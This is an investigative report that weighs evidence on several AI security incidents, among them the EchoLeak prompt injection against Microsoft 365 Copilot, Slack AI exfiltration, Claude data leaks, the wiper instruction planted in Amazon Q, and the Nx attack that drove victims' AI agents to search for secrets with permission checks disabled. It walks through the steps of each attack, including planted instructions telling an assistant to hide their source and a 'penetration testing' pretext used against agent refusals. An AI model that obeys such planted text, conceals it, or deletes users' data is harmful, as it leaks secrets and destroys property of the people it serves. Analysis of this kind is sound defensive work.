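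5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. The page accepted images only from a list of approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch outside addresses on request. Teams therefore delivered the data to the attacker's server.

The email also told its "recipient" never to mention it, citing compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer didn't show where the instructions had come from. Aim counted three vulnerabilities in this chain, but they share one CVE number.

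Aim's term "zero-click" is accurate but easy to misread. The employee didn't have to open the email or click a link, but did have to ask Copilot a question that matched the email. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* notes that Aim's video shows the victim asking such a question. By contrast, SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) says that Copilot's automated processing was enough to trigger the whole attack, which would have made it much more reliable than Aim's account suggests.

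The design wasn't entirely new either. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which an emailed instruction made Copilot hide inbox data in a link that the user still had to click. The programmer Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. These precedents made Aim's report plausible even before Microsoft confirmed it. They also mean that EchoLeak can be called a first only for working without a click.

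### Four documents compared

The main documents are Aim's disclosure, Microsoft's advisory, the CVE record and the case study by Reddy and Gujral. Their authors had very different access to the evidence.

| Document | What it adds | What its authors could know |
|---|---|---|
| Aim's disclosure | The mechanism, parts of the email, the web addresses | Results of their own tests, but not how Copilot searches or what other people had done |
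| Microsoft's advisory | Confirmation, severity, the fix | The code, the service and its logs |
| CVE record | An identifier, a classification, scores, dates | Microsoft's part: the same as the advisory. Additions by CISA and NVD: largely public material |
| Reddy and Gujral | A threat model and a list of defences | Only what others had published |

Aim's disclosure is the only one of the four with first-hand evidence of the attack working, but it gives no success rate. Ravia says the long email was enough to make Copilot retrieve it for "various topics" and doesn't say how many questions the team tried. Aim also didn't know which retrieval system Copilot used, so it based part of its explanation on a test of a separate OpenAI model.

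Aim's two texts conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. According to Ravia, Aim knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. But *EchoLeak*, Aim Security's page about the flaw, states in its Q&A that customers could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If so, some organisations may not have been exposed.

In a short advisory, Microsoft described the flaw as "AI command injection in M365 Copilot", rated it critical and told customers they didn't need to do anything, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The advisory came out a day after Microsoft's regular monthly patches, and the security firm Sophos left it out of its June totals. It still establishes that the flaw existed.

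The CVE record repeats the advisory's description in one sentence and doesn't mention email. It has the tag for products offered only as a hosted service and a dash in place of an affected version. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while NVD gave it 7.5 because its analysts saw no effect on data integrity or on anything outside the vulnerable component.

Several parts of the record changed after publication:

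- CISA's note "Exploitation: none" was there within an hour, according to the change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Three days later CISA had raised its estimate of the technical impact from "partial" to "total" and kept the "none".
- A link to Aim's page arrived on 4 August 2025. Until then the only reference was Microsoft's advisory, so a reader of the record had no direct route to the finders' evidence.
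- Microsoft moved the flaw from "command injection" to a broader class of injection flaws. The copy kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), still has the old class.

As with the Claude Code record, such an early "none" means only that nobody had publicly reported exploitation.

Reddy and Gujral's case study does not independently confirm the flaw. The two researchers at George Washington University state in their limitations section that they "did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments". Elsewhere they say that ticks in a table of defences indicate full coverage "in our tests", although they describe the mapping as theoretical in the table's caption. The limitations section is more believable because it describes their method directly. They published the paper in a symposium series of the AAAI, an AI research association, but publication there is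 not evidence that anyone reproduced the attack.

The paper is still useful for its clear account of the attacker's position and the defences that might have stopped each step, but it is less careful about what happened. Its title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, and the text contrasts it with earlier attacks that had "no confirmed real-world breaches", which suggests that EchoLeak was a breach. Yet the paper also says that private disclosure prevented harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes EchoLeak more carefully, as a "controlled research chain", and says that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

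### Who said that no customers were affected

Sources report Microsoft's statement about customer impact with different degrees of certainty. In a statement to Goldman, a Microsoft spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the issue "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". Goldman paraphrases this as customers being unaffected. Aim's wording is the firmest, with both Ravia and the company's page saying that Microsoft "has confirmed that no customers were affected". Ravia also writes that Aim Labs is "not aware" of any affected customers, but this adds little evidence because Aim couldn't see other companies' systems.

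Reports of the advisory also vary. According to SC Media, Microsoft said the flaw had not been exploited in the wild, while SiliconANGLE says Microsoft had found no evidence of exploitation. In its next paragraph, SiliconANGLE states as fact that there were no attacks. Reddy and Gujral credit Microsoft with the "no evidence" wording, but they cite The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), which makes the statement without attributing it to Microsoft.

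"No evidence of exploitation" means that a search found none, so it is only as reliable as the search. It neither implies nor follows from "no customers affected", which is a claim about what happened to customers. An attacker might have used the exploit and got nothing, leaving no customer affected, or might have taken data without leaving a trace that anyone found. "Affected" is also ambiguous, because Aim says in a single answer on its page that no customers were affected and that the reader's organisation was very likely at risk.

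Microsoft was best placed to look for victims because it ran Copilot, hosted the mailboxes and operated the Teams service that the attack used to send data out. It could have searched for Teams requests matching the attack. Customers had much less evidence, because their network logs would have shown a browser loading an image from a Microsoft address. In an earlier version of the attack, which needed a click, the browser went straight to the attacker's server, so a search of the Teams logs alone would have missed that version.

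In the statement, the spokesperson didn't specify which logs Microsoft searched, how far back they went or which versions of the attack it looked for. The advisory's format leaves little room for such details. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the notice for a later Copilot flaw, has an "exploited" field with the value "No" and a stock paragraph about transparency that also appears in Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. A "No" in this field is the vendor's own answer, and readers can't tell from it how thoroughly the vendor investigated.

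Microsoft's statement deserves real weight, especially as nobody has identified a victim. The accurate wording is "Microsoft says that no customers were affected". Windows Central went further, stating in the full headline of *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* that there was no data breach.

### A fix that leaves nothing to test

Outsiders can repeat the Claude Code test on an old version, but not the attack on Copilot, because Microsoft changed the service for everyone at once and offers no old version. If Aim's email fails today, that shows only that the attack no longer works.

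This also limits what later demonstrations can prove. CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* lists six public proofs of concept on GitHub. They may illustrate the technique, but none can now show that Copilot was vulnerable. Reddy and Gujral plan an open-source imitation of Copilot for teaching and testing, but it would have the same limit.

SC Media found evidence supporting the last step of the attack that did not come from Aim. A Microsoft employee had explained on a forum for Teams developers that Teams uses the address in question to fetch and store external images. For the other steps, readers depend on Aim's account and Microsoft's acceptance of it.

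### Errors in later copies

Some later accounts got basic facts wrong, and a few invented victims. *Inside CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak)* (diskordia, 2025), an article from the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box, is the worst example for people who write teaching material. It says that "threat actors quietly exfiltrated sensitive data" but names no source or victim. It also says that Microsoft issued no traditional advisory, though the advisory had come out six weeks earlier.

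Rankiteo's *Aim Security*, an incident page that looks automated, lists the case under the name of the company that found the flaw and describes an attack with "customers data leaks". It cites the SC Media article as its source, but that article reports that nobody exploited the flaw.

Other mistakes are smaller but can spoil a search or a timeline:

- **A truncated number.** The security firm Positive Technologies has two entries for EchoLeak. *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) has the right number, but *PT-2025-25295 · Undefined · Undefined* (2025) drops the last digit and gives CVE-2025-3271. The text of the second entry is a string of hashtags and a headline, and it names no affected product.
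- **A wrong patch year.** Miller (2026), in *Microsoft Addresses Critical EchoLeak Vulnerability in M365 Copilot AI*, wrote on 16 June 2026 that Microsoft had "recently" fixed the flaw. The fix was then a year old.
- **Two flaws merged.** Rescana's *CVE-2025-32711* treats EchoLeak and SearchLeak as one attack. SearchLeak is a 2026 flaw with its own number, CVE-2026-42824, and it needs a click, as ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* explains.
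- **Advice that no longer applies.** vuln.today's *CVE-2025-32711* suggests workarounds "pending patch", and CVEFeed tells users to update to the latest version. Customers had nothing to install.
- **A misleading date.** Ravia's article now sits on the website of Cato Networks, where Aim's researchers work today, with the date 31 May 2025. A timeline based on that date would wrongly have Aim publishing before Microsoft's advisory.

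None of these errors casts doubt on the flaw. They show why the number of pages repeating a claim is poor evidence for it, since most of these pages get their information from the same two parties.

### Verdicts on the six claims

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists | Established, for Copilot before the fix | Microsoft confirmed and fixed it, and Aim published the mechanism |
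| Someone demonstrated it | Established, with an unknown success rate | Aim showed a working attack and Microsoft accepted the report, but no outsider repeated it on Copilot |
| Attackers used it | Not established | No victim, log or investigator supports it, and Microsoft denies it |
| It did the stated damage | Not established | Neither Aim nor Microsoft reports any loss, and neither supports the figures of 160 incidents and $200 million that circulate with EchoLeak's name |
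| An AI agent did the stated share of the work | Established for Copilot's part in the demonstration | Copilot retrieved the data and built the web address, but people designed the attack, and nobody claims that an attacker's agent took part |
| A named actor was responsible | No such claim to assess | The "threat actors" in the Hack The Box article have no name and no evidence behind them |

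## Ray and Slack AI: when the vendor disagrees

Microsoft accepted the EchoLeak report and fixed the flaw. Anyscale, which develops the software Ray, and the workplace chat company Slack each responded to a report by saying that the behaviour was intended. A vendor that says this sometimes means that the attack doesn't work, which a test can check. In other cases the vendor agrees that the attack works but denies that its product is at fault, and no test can settle that disagreement about responsibility.

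### Why Anyscale disputes the Ray flaw

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI workloads, such as model training, across a cluster of machines. It isn't an AI agent, though companies build AI products on it. Users send jobs to the cluster through an interface in Ray's web dashboard. In 2023 this interface didn't check who was sending a job, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run a command on the cluster with a single web request.

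The security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023. One of them, a missing login check, became CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) reports that the company had fixed the other four by 30 November. It says the missing login check is not "a vulnerability, or even a bug".

Anyscale's reasoning is that Ray exists to run whatever code its users submit, so its security boundary lies outside the cluster. The owner has to keep untrusted machines, including everything on the public internet, from reaching it. Anyscale also feared that a built-in login would offer a "facade of security" and make owners careless about their networks. But it granted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a later release.

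Anyscale and the finders agreed from the start that anyone who can reach Ray's job interface can run code. Anyscale says so in its own description of Ray.

### A record with several weak spots

MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) has the "disputed" tag and includes the vendor's position in the description, so the record contains both views, as the rules for disputed records allow. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the copy in Google's database of open-source flaws, still had the tag after an update on 24 October 2026.

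Someone who relied on the record alone could go wrong in at least three ways:

- **Versions.** The record names only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. The security firm Oligo found attackers using the same behaviour in later, fully updated versions, which a scanner that compares version numbers could pass as safe.
- **Type of flaw.** CISA's addition to the record classifies the flaw as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests for them. Bishop Fox (2023) had at first swapped the CVE numbers of that flaw and the missing login check, and corrected the mistake on 4 December 2023. The wrong label is probably a leftover.
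- **Exploitation.** CISA's note says "poc", for proof of concept, and dates from 29 March 2024. By then Oligo had already reported real attacks.

The "disputed" tag can also hide the flaw. According to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, many scanners ignore disputed records, and OSV didn't list this one when Oligo checked in 2024. For this reason, Oligo called the flaw a "shadow vulnerability" and named it ShadowRay.

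### The attacks of 2024

Oligo's researchers examined Ray dashboards that were open to the internet and found that intruders had already used them. The job histories contained the intruders' commands, including some that had successfully printed the machines' password hashes. The researchers also found cryptocurrency miners and open connections through which the attackers could run more commands. Oligo published server addresses and other indicators of compromise, and notified many of the affected companies.

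This is direct evidence of use against real targets. Oligo did not name the victims, and it has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a product that detects attacks on running software, which it says scanners can't do here. Still, the evidence is specific, and Anyscale did not contest it. In its March 2024 reply, Anyscale wrote that Oligo had reported malicious exploitation of "some misconfigured" clusters, and it released a tool for finding open ports.

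According to TechTarget, Anyscale had received no reports of exploitation. This is weak evidence against Oligo's account, because Anyscale's paid service had authentication turned on, and people who run the free software have no particular reason to tell Anyscale about a break-in.

Oligo's evidence for when the attacks began is weaker. The earliest miner it noticed dated from 21 February 2024. It got the earlier date, 5 September 2023, from public data showing that a related internet address had accepted connections on the same port since then. Oligo wrote that the breach "might have started" before the flaw became public, but it opened the same article by stating without qualification that exploitation had gone on for seven months. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a catalogue of attack campaigns, lists September 2023 as "First Seen" without the caveat. It cites only one reference for the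 date, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Oligo's figure of almost a billion dollars is an estimate of what the machines that "might have been compromised" were worth, and nobody has shown a loss of that size.

eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability* credits Oligo with discovering the flaw, although Bishop Fox, Haex and Protect AI had reported it months earlier. Oligo's own contribution was to find the attacks.

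### Exposed is not compromised

Oligo reported a second campaign on 18 November 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) write that more than 230,000 Ray servers were "exposed to the internet". At least one incident tracker wrongly gives this as the number of compromised servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that only "a portion" were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised, and that some were honeypots, but they don't say how large the portion was.

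The figures in circulation count different things:

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| "Thousands", March 2024 | Oligo Security | Servers it considered compromised |
| "Hundreds", March 2024 | Oligo Security | Compromised clusters, each with many machines |
| 315, 28 March 2024 | Censys | Hosts it called affected, after scanning for open Ray dashboards |
| More than 230,000, November 2025 | Lumelsky and Elbaz | Ray servers exposed to the internet |

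The third figure, 315 hosts, comes from *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), a notice by Censys, a company that scans the internet. This figure is hard to reconcile with thousands of compromised public servers. The difference may be because a single open dashboard can control many machines that a scan doesn't see, in which case 315 hosts would be consistent with hundreds of clusters. Some owners may also have closed their dashboards after Oligo's warning. Censys could not determine which versions the hosts ran, so calling them "affected" also claims more than it established.

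The growth since 2024 is equally uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz say they saw "a few thousand" exposed servers in their first study, but 200,000 is described as a tenfold increase in a caption in the same article. An increase from a few thousand would be closer to fiftyfold. They took the newer count from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

The evidence that attacks took place in 2025 is much stronger than the evidence for their scale. The attackers kept their programs in a public repository on GitLab, a code-sharing site, so Oligo could watch the code change from day to day. Infected machines fetched updates from the repository every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November after Oligo reported it. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked them a week later, and they opened a new account within two hours.

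The attackers used other people's processors to mine cryptocurrency, and Oligo reports that they took database passwords. Oligo describes one cluster with more than a thousand active machines, many running at full load. On another server, it found 240 GB of source code, models and data that the attackers could access. Oligo doesn't show that anyone copied these files, so they are again best described as "exposed".

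The article's headline theme is that attackers used "AI to attack AI". Lumelsky and Elbaz base this on the style of the attack code, which had tidy explanatory comments, pointless status messages and careful error handling. A language model may well have written the code, but people can write like that too, and no AI company has published prompts or logs that would confirm a model was used. Even if a model wrote the code, that wouldn't mean an AI agent ran the attack. The name IronErn440 comes from the attackers' account and doesn't identify them.

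### Whose fault is an open dashboard?

Lumelsky and Elbaz come close to Anyscale's view in one passage. They say the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed" and call the result "a configuration vulnerability at scale". Two parties can describe the same event in almost the same terms and still disagree about whether the product has a flaw.

Anyscale's best argument is that it documented the limit. Ray's security pages make whoever runs the platform responsible for isolating it, and a cluster on a properly closed network doesn't have the problem. Another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, also shows that the company doesn't dismiss every report about the job interface. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains for Anyscale how a malicious web page could get through to Ray on a developer's own laptop:

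1. Ray tried to block requests from web pages by rejecting any whose browser label began with "Mozilla".
2. Firefox and Safari let a page change that label, so the check could fail.
3. The attacker also used DNS rebinding, a trick that makes the browser treat the attacker's site and the local Ray dashboard as the same site.
4. The page could then send a job, and Ray ran it.

As in the disputed case, an attacker ran code through the job interface, but here the developer had kept Ray on a local machine. Anyscale accepted the report and fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0. When CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 17 August 2026, Saglam wrote that the listing was accurate.

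The case against Anyscale is that the setups and instructions users relied on contributed to their mistake. Oligo found that many ready-made setups on GitHub opened the dashboard on every network connection, and that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a common system for running software on clusters, encouraged people to expose it. The industry experts Oligo spoke to hadn't heard of the job interface. A written warning does little for people following an official guide that contradicts it, so at least part of the responsibility seems to lie with those who wrote the guides and chose the defaults.

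Anyscale eventually added token authentication to Ray in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. With it switched on, the cluster rejects jobs submitted without a shared secret, called a token, but it was off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* classified that default as a new flaw, scored it 9.3 out of 10 and credited the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh.

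The new record, CVE-2025-34351, lasted six days. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) shows that VulnCheck rejected it on 2 December at the request of MITRE's Root, because it "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". The rejection is based on what Anyscale meant the product to do, without disputing that an unprotected Ray cluster would run a stranger's code. The notice also states that the number conflicts with CVE-2023-48022. The programme therefore still publishes one record about the missing login check, marked as disputed, but has withdrawn as invalid a second record about nearly the same behaviour.

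According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication by default for local clusters, though a cluster started manually without a token still runs unprotected, with a warning. Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters. According to the security pages, a token is still no substitute for a controlled network. Anyscale has added most of the protection its critics wanted but has not agreed that the lack of it was a vulnerability.

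### Slack AI: an answer to a different question

Slack AI answers employees' questions from their company's chat messages. The security firm PromptArmor described an attack on it in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (2024). The attacker needed an account in the same workspace, but no access to the victim's private channel:

1. The victim stores an API key in a private channel.
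2. The attacker creates a public channel and posts an instruction there for Slack AI.
3. The victim asks Slack AI for the key. Slack AI finds the private message and also the attacker's instruction, because every member's search covers public channels.
4. Slack AI follows the instruction and shows a link that invites the victim to log in again. The link's address contains the key.
5. If the victim clicks, the key goes to the attacker's server.

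PromptArmor reported this to Slack on 14 August 2024. PromptArmor says Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that letting members search public channels they haven't joined is "intended behavior". Members can indeed search those channels, which explains how the instruction reached Slack AI but not why a private key should end up in a link to a stranger's server. PromptArmor thought Slack had misunderstood the report and published it on 20 August.

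Slack then announced that it had deployed a patch. It said a malicious workspace member could "phish users for certain data" under "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack thus confirmed that the attack was possible, after first calling the evidence insufficient. Its two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Slack could intend public search without intending the leak. But headlines saying that Slack called the leak itself intended go further than the reply PromptArmor quoted.

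Slack had fair points too. The attack needed an insider and a click. PromptArmor suggested that Slack AI's new ability to read uploaded files might let an outsider plant the instruction, but it hadn't tested this. PromptArmor also gave Slack only six days before publishing, whereas Aim Labs waited about five months for Microsoft to fix EchoLeak. A security firm has a commercial reason to publish early. But Slack produced the patch only after the public report.

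### Reproduction, and reports that end in silence

When a vendor says an attack doesn't work, the best reply is a successful test by a third party. Anyone can test the Ray attack by installing an old version and sending it a job. Lumelsky and Elbaz also recognised published proofs of concept in the attackers' commands. Third parties can no longer test the Slack AI attack because of the patch, so readers have to rely on Slack's statement.

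A repeat test can't show who should have prevented the attack. Running commands on an open Ray cluster again wouldn't help settle the argument with Anyscale. Evidence about the documentation, the default settings and how people actually install the product would help.

Researchers also complain that a vendor can keep a flaw out of the public record. The vendor can accept a report through its bug bounty programme, pay the finder, change a hosted service and publish nothing. Outsiders then have only the finder's account, if the finder is free to publish one.

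A reproduced attack can leave little official record even without a secret settlement, as a flaw in Anthropic's Claude shows. In *Claude Pirate* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document could make Claude upload a user's data to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude ran code in an environment that could contact only approved addresses, but these included Anthropic's own file service. Anthropic's bounty programme closed the report as out of scope. The company later told Rehberger that such reports were in scope and that it had closed his because of a process error.

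In January 2026 PromptArmor used the same route to take files from Cowork, a newer Anthropic product, and described the attack in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. A second team had now got the same result in a second product, which is good evidence that the route worked. Neither write-up gives a CVE number. Anthropic's documentation had already warned that Claude could leak data in this way and advised users to watch what it did and stop it if necessary. Like Anyscale's warning about open networks, this left users to prevent an attack that the vendor knew was possible.

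## Amazon Q and Nx: vendor post-mortems on tampered coding tools

In the summer of 2025, outsiders got malicious code into two coding tools, Amazon Q and Nx. Both vendors admitted it, and neither could reply that its software was working as intended. Amazon Q contains an AI agent. Nx, which builds and tests JavaScript projects, doesn't, but its malicious versions tried to make AI agents on victims' machines search for secrets. Since the attacks were undisputed, readers mainly needed the vendors to tell them how long the code was available, whether it ran and whom it harmed.

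### How a wiping instruction got into Amazon Q

The Amazon Q Developer extension adds Amazon's coding agent to the editor Visual Studio Code. Its code is public on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change through a pull request. According to Amazon's cloud division (AWS, 2025), an attacker used a pull request to read an access token from the memory of CodeBuild, the service that automatically built the project. The token allowed the attacker to add code directly to the repository.

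The attacker added an instruction telling the agent to return the computer to a "near-factory state" and delete the user's files and cloud resources, with settings that let the agent use every tool without asking. The attacker also added a short downloader that put the instruction into the extension only when Amazon built a public release, so tests wouldn't reveal it.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, reconstructed the timeline from public records on his blog, mbgsec (2025). With Amazon's notices added, it looks like this:

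| Time (UTC, July 2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 and 20:30 | The account "lkmanka58" adds the instruction, then the downloader |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 with the malicious code |
| 18 July, 23:21 | A pull request with three reviewers removes the downloader |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases the clean version 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | The news site 404 Media reports the attack |
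| 24 July, 01:00 | Amazon publishes its first bulletin |
| 26 July, 01:00 | Amazon revises the bulletin and adds one about CodeBuild |
| 30 July, 00:34 | Amazon publishes CVE-2025-8217 |

Release records show that version 1.84.0 was current for about 31 hours. After releasing the clean version, Amazon said nothing publicly for days. The press report came more than four days after that release, and Amazon's bulletin followed about eleven hours later. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, gives a different order, in which researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and it released version 1.85.0 the next day. That would mean a week of exposure followed by a prompt announcement. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* noted that Amazon's spokespeople had not explained the delay on the record.

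### Three wordings of one bulletin

Amazon changed its account over two days. In the first version of AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), which a news feed preserved, Amazon wrote that someone had "attempted" a code modification and that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". By the time Toulas quoted the bulletin on 25 July, Amazon had added that "a deeper forensic analysis" had found an actual change to the code.

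In the current text, AWS admits that its token had inappropriate permissions and that the malicious code went out with the extension. The page has an "updated" date but doesn't list what changed, so a reader who sees only today's version can't tell that Amazon first described a successful attack as an attempt. In the statement Toulas added to his article on 26 July, the spokesperson still called the attack "an attempt to exploit a known issue".

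### Did the instruction run?

Amazon ruled out damage because the malicious code contained a syntax error. AWS states in its bulletin that the code was "unsuccessful in executing". But Amazon's CVE record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, states that the code "executes when the extension is launched" and that the error only stops it from calling Amazon Q. *CodeBreach* (2026), by the security firm Wiz, likewise says that the payload ran on users' machines but failed because of a typo. The attacker's program most likely started, but the AI agent never received the instruction.

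The cloud commentator Corey Quinn objected that Amazon couldn't know this. The instruction told the agent to log its deletions in a file on the victim's own machine, and Quinn pointed out, in remarks quoted by the technology news site The Stack, that Amazon had no access to those machines. This is a good objection to any claim based on customers' logs, but Amazon based its claim on the code. If the error really blocked the call, it did so in every copy, and Amazon didn't need to inspect anyone's computer.

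The bulletin doesn't identify the error, which makes this harder to check. But it does give a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for version 1.84.0, so anyone who kept a copy can confirm that they have the right file and then examine it. None of the critics named a user who lost data, so Amazon's claim that the instruction destroyed nothing is well supported.

It is harder to know why the attack failed. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the hacker told 404 Media the wiper was "designed to be defective". That may be true, but a deliberate error can look just like an accidental one. In *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, 404 Media judged the risk of computers being wiped to be low and attributed to the hacker the claim that far worse was possible.

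An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) says "safeguards" prevented damage, but Amazon attributes the lack of damage only to the attacker's error. The summary also counts nearly a million exposed users, a figure that matches the extension's total installs since launch, not the number of people who received version 1.84.0. The attack also required Amazon Q's separate command-line program.

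The CVE record also needs careful reading. Amazon chose to assign a CVE number to the tampered extension, as the CVE rules allow. It classified the problem as embedded malicious code and rated it medium, at 5.1 out of 10. CISA's note again reads "Exploitation: none", although an attacker had inserted the code and Amazon had delivered it to users. The record covers only the extension, but The Stack uses the same number for the CodeBuild weakness that let the attacker in, probably because Amazon's second bulletin is ambiguous about what the number covers.

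### How attackers took over the Nx packages

Developers download Nx from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The Nx team published a long advisory on GitHub, which GCVE's *MAL-2025-41439* (2025) reproduces, and Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, wrote the company's post-mortem. Together they describe an attack in four steps:

1. The attacker opened a pull request with shell commands in its title. An automatic check that was only supposed to print the title ran the commands.
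2. The check had permission to write to the Nx repository, even when an outsider triggered it. The commands could therefore start the workflow that publishes Nx.
3. A modified script in that workflow sent the attacker the team's npm token.
4. Two days later, on 26 August 2025, the attacker used the token to publish malicious versions.

Someone posted a warning on X about the faulty check about six hours after the Nx team added it on 21 August. The team removed the check from the main branch the next day but left copies on older branches, and it believes the attacker used one of those. The team reproduced the attack on 27 August, which is much better evidence for the root cause than a plausible explanation alone.

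When a developer installed a malicious version of Nx, a script collected passwords, tokens and other secrets and posted them in a new public repository on the developer's GitHub account. It also added a shutdown command to the files that run whenever a terminal opens. Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. Opening their editor was enough, because the company's editor extension, Nx Console, automatically downloaded the latest version of Nx to check its version number.

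Strumpflohner writes that the packages were active for four hours "before being completely removed". According to the advisory's timeline, npm removed the main package after 4 hours and 12 minutes but didn't remove two smaller packages until the next morning, almost 12 hours after their release. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, gives a figure of just over five hours.

The leaks lasted longer than any of these figures suggests. The security firm GitGuardian (2025) found that secrets kept leaking until 15:36 on 27 August, many hours after npm removed the main package. Removing a package from the registry doesn't delete the copies that people have already downloaded.

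### How many people lost data

The Nx team didn't publish a victim count, and it was poorly placed to make one because the stolen data was in other people's GitHub accounts. Outside researchers could count the public repositories while they lasted. The two main sets of figures come from GitGuardian and from Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*:

| What they counted | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, from 26 August | Over 1,700 users with leaked secrets | 1,346 repositories, of which 1,079 contained secrets |
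| Different secrets in the first wave | Over 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Private repositories made public, from 28 August | Over 6,700, from at least 480 accounts | 10,767 |
| Last wave, from 31 August | Over 500 repositories from one organisation | No figure |

The two firms report fairly similar numbers of secrets, but different numbers of accounts and private repositories. Some of the difference comes from comparing repositories with users. The script made a new repository each time it ran, so one user could have several. That would normally make the number of repositories higher than the number of users, but here it is lower. GitGuardian made its first count on 27 August, so it may have missed cases that Wiz found later. Neither firm explains the gap of about 4,000 private repositories.

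GitGuardian's summary also describes the 1,079 repositories as "compromised developer systems", but repositories and systems are different units. SC Media's *Massive toll of Nx npm supply chain attack examined* repeats a total of more than 2,000 accounts, which looks like the sum of Wiz's figures for the two waves, 1,700 and 480. The attackers used tokens from the first wave to carry out the second, so some people are probably in both figures.

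The attack exposed secrets from well over a thousand users and made thousands of private repositories public. The number of users who ran the malicious script is unknown and may be larger, since Wiz says the script posted data only if it could use GitHub's command-line tool on the victim's machine.

### How much the AI agents did

The script looked on each machine for the AI agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started any it found with permission checks switched off and asked them to list files that might contain something valuable. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) called this one of the first attacks of its kind, but the agents contributed little to the theft.

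Wiz found that about half the victims had at least one of these agents and that the agents led to theft in under a quarter of cases. More than 20,000 files leaked through this route, but they contained fewer than 100 different valid secrets. Ordinary code collected the GitHub and npm tokens directly, and the attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to open the private repositories.

GitGuardian similarly found that 95 of the 366 machines where the script targeted an agent produced the requested list. It thinks many agents refused. Some certainly did, but Wiz's broader explanation is more convincing. Wiz found that Claude rejected almost a quarter of requests, but also that some users had run out of credit, some agents lacked valid login details, and some searched only the folder that contained Nx.

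The attackers changed the request several times during the attack. One version told the agent that it was doing authorised penetration testing, a legitimate security test, and Wiz linked that phrase to refusals. So it is established that the attackers used victims' AI agents, but it would be wrong to say that the agents carried out the attack.

### What a good post-mortem contains

A dated timeline in a post-mortem lets readers compare the vendor's account with other records. Knowing the root cause helps them judge whether the fix is likely to work. A list of affected versions and indicators of compromise lets users check their own machines. The vendor should also explain what its logs can't show and record any revisions to the post-mortem, since others may already have repeated an early mistake.

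| Element | Amazon's two bulletins | Nx's advisory and post-mortem |
|---|---|---|
| Dated timeline | Only publication and update dates | Times to the minute, with one contradiction |
| Root cause | The token and how the attacker got it, but not when | Each step, including the team's failed first fix |
| Affected versions | Version 1.84.0 | Every malicious version of eight packages |
| Indicators | The hash, and general advice on reviewing logs | Repository names, file names and added commands |
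| Limits of the logs | Not discussed | The attacker's pull request is gone, and uncertain steps begin "we believe" |
| Record of revisions | An update date, with the old text replaced | A promise of updates and a list of completed tasks, but no list of changes to the text |

The Nx advisory gives two different times for version 20.9.0 of four smaller packages, 6:39 PM in one place and 8:42 PM in another. Readers can notice this contradiction only because the Nx team published so much detail. Amazon's bulletins have fewer visible errors, partly because they give less information.

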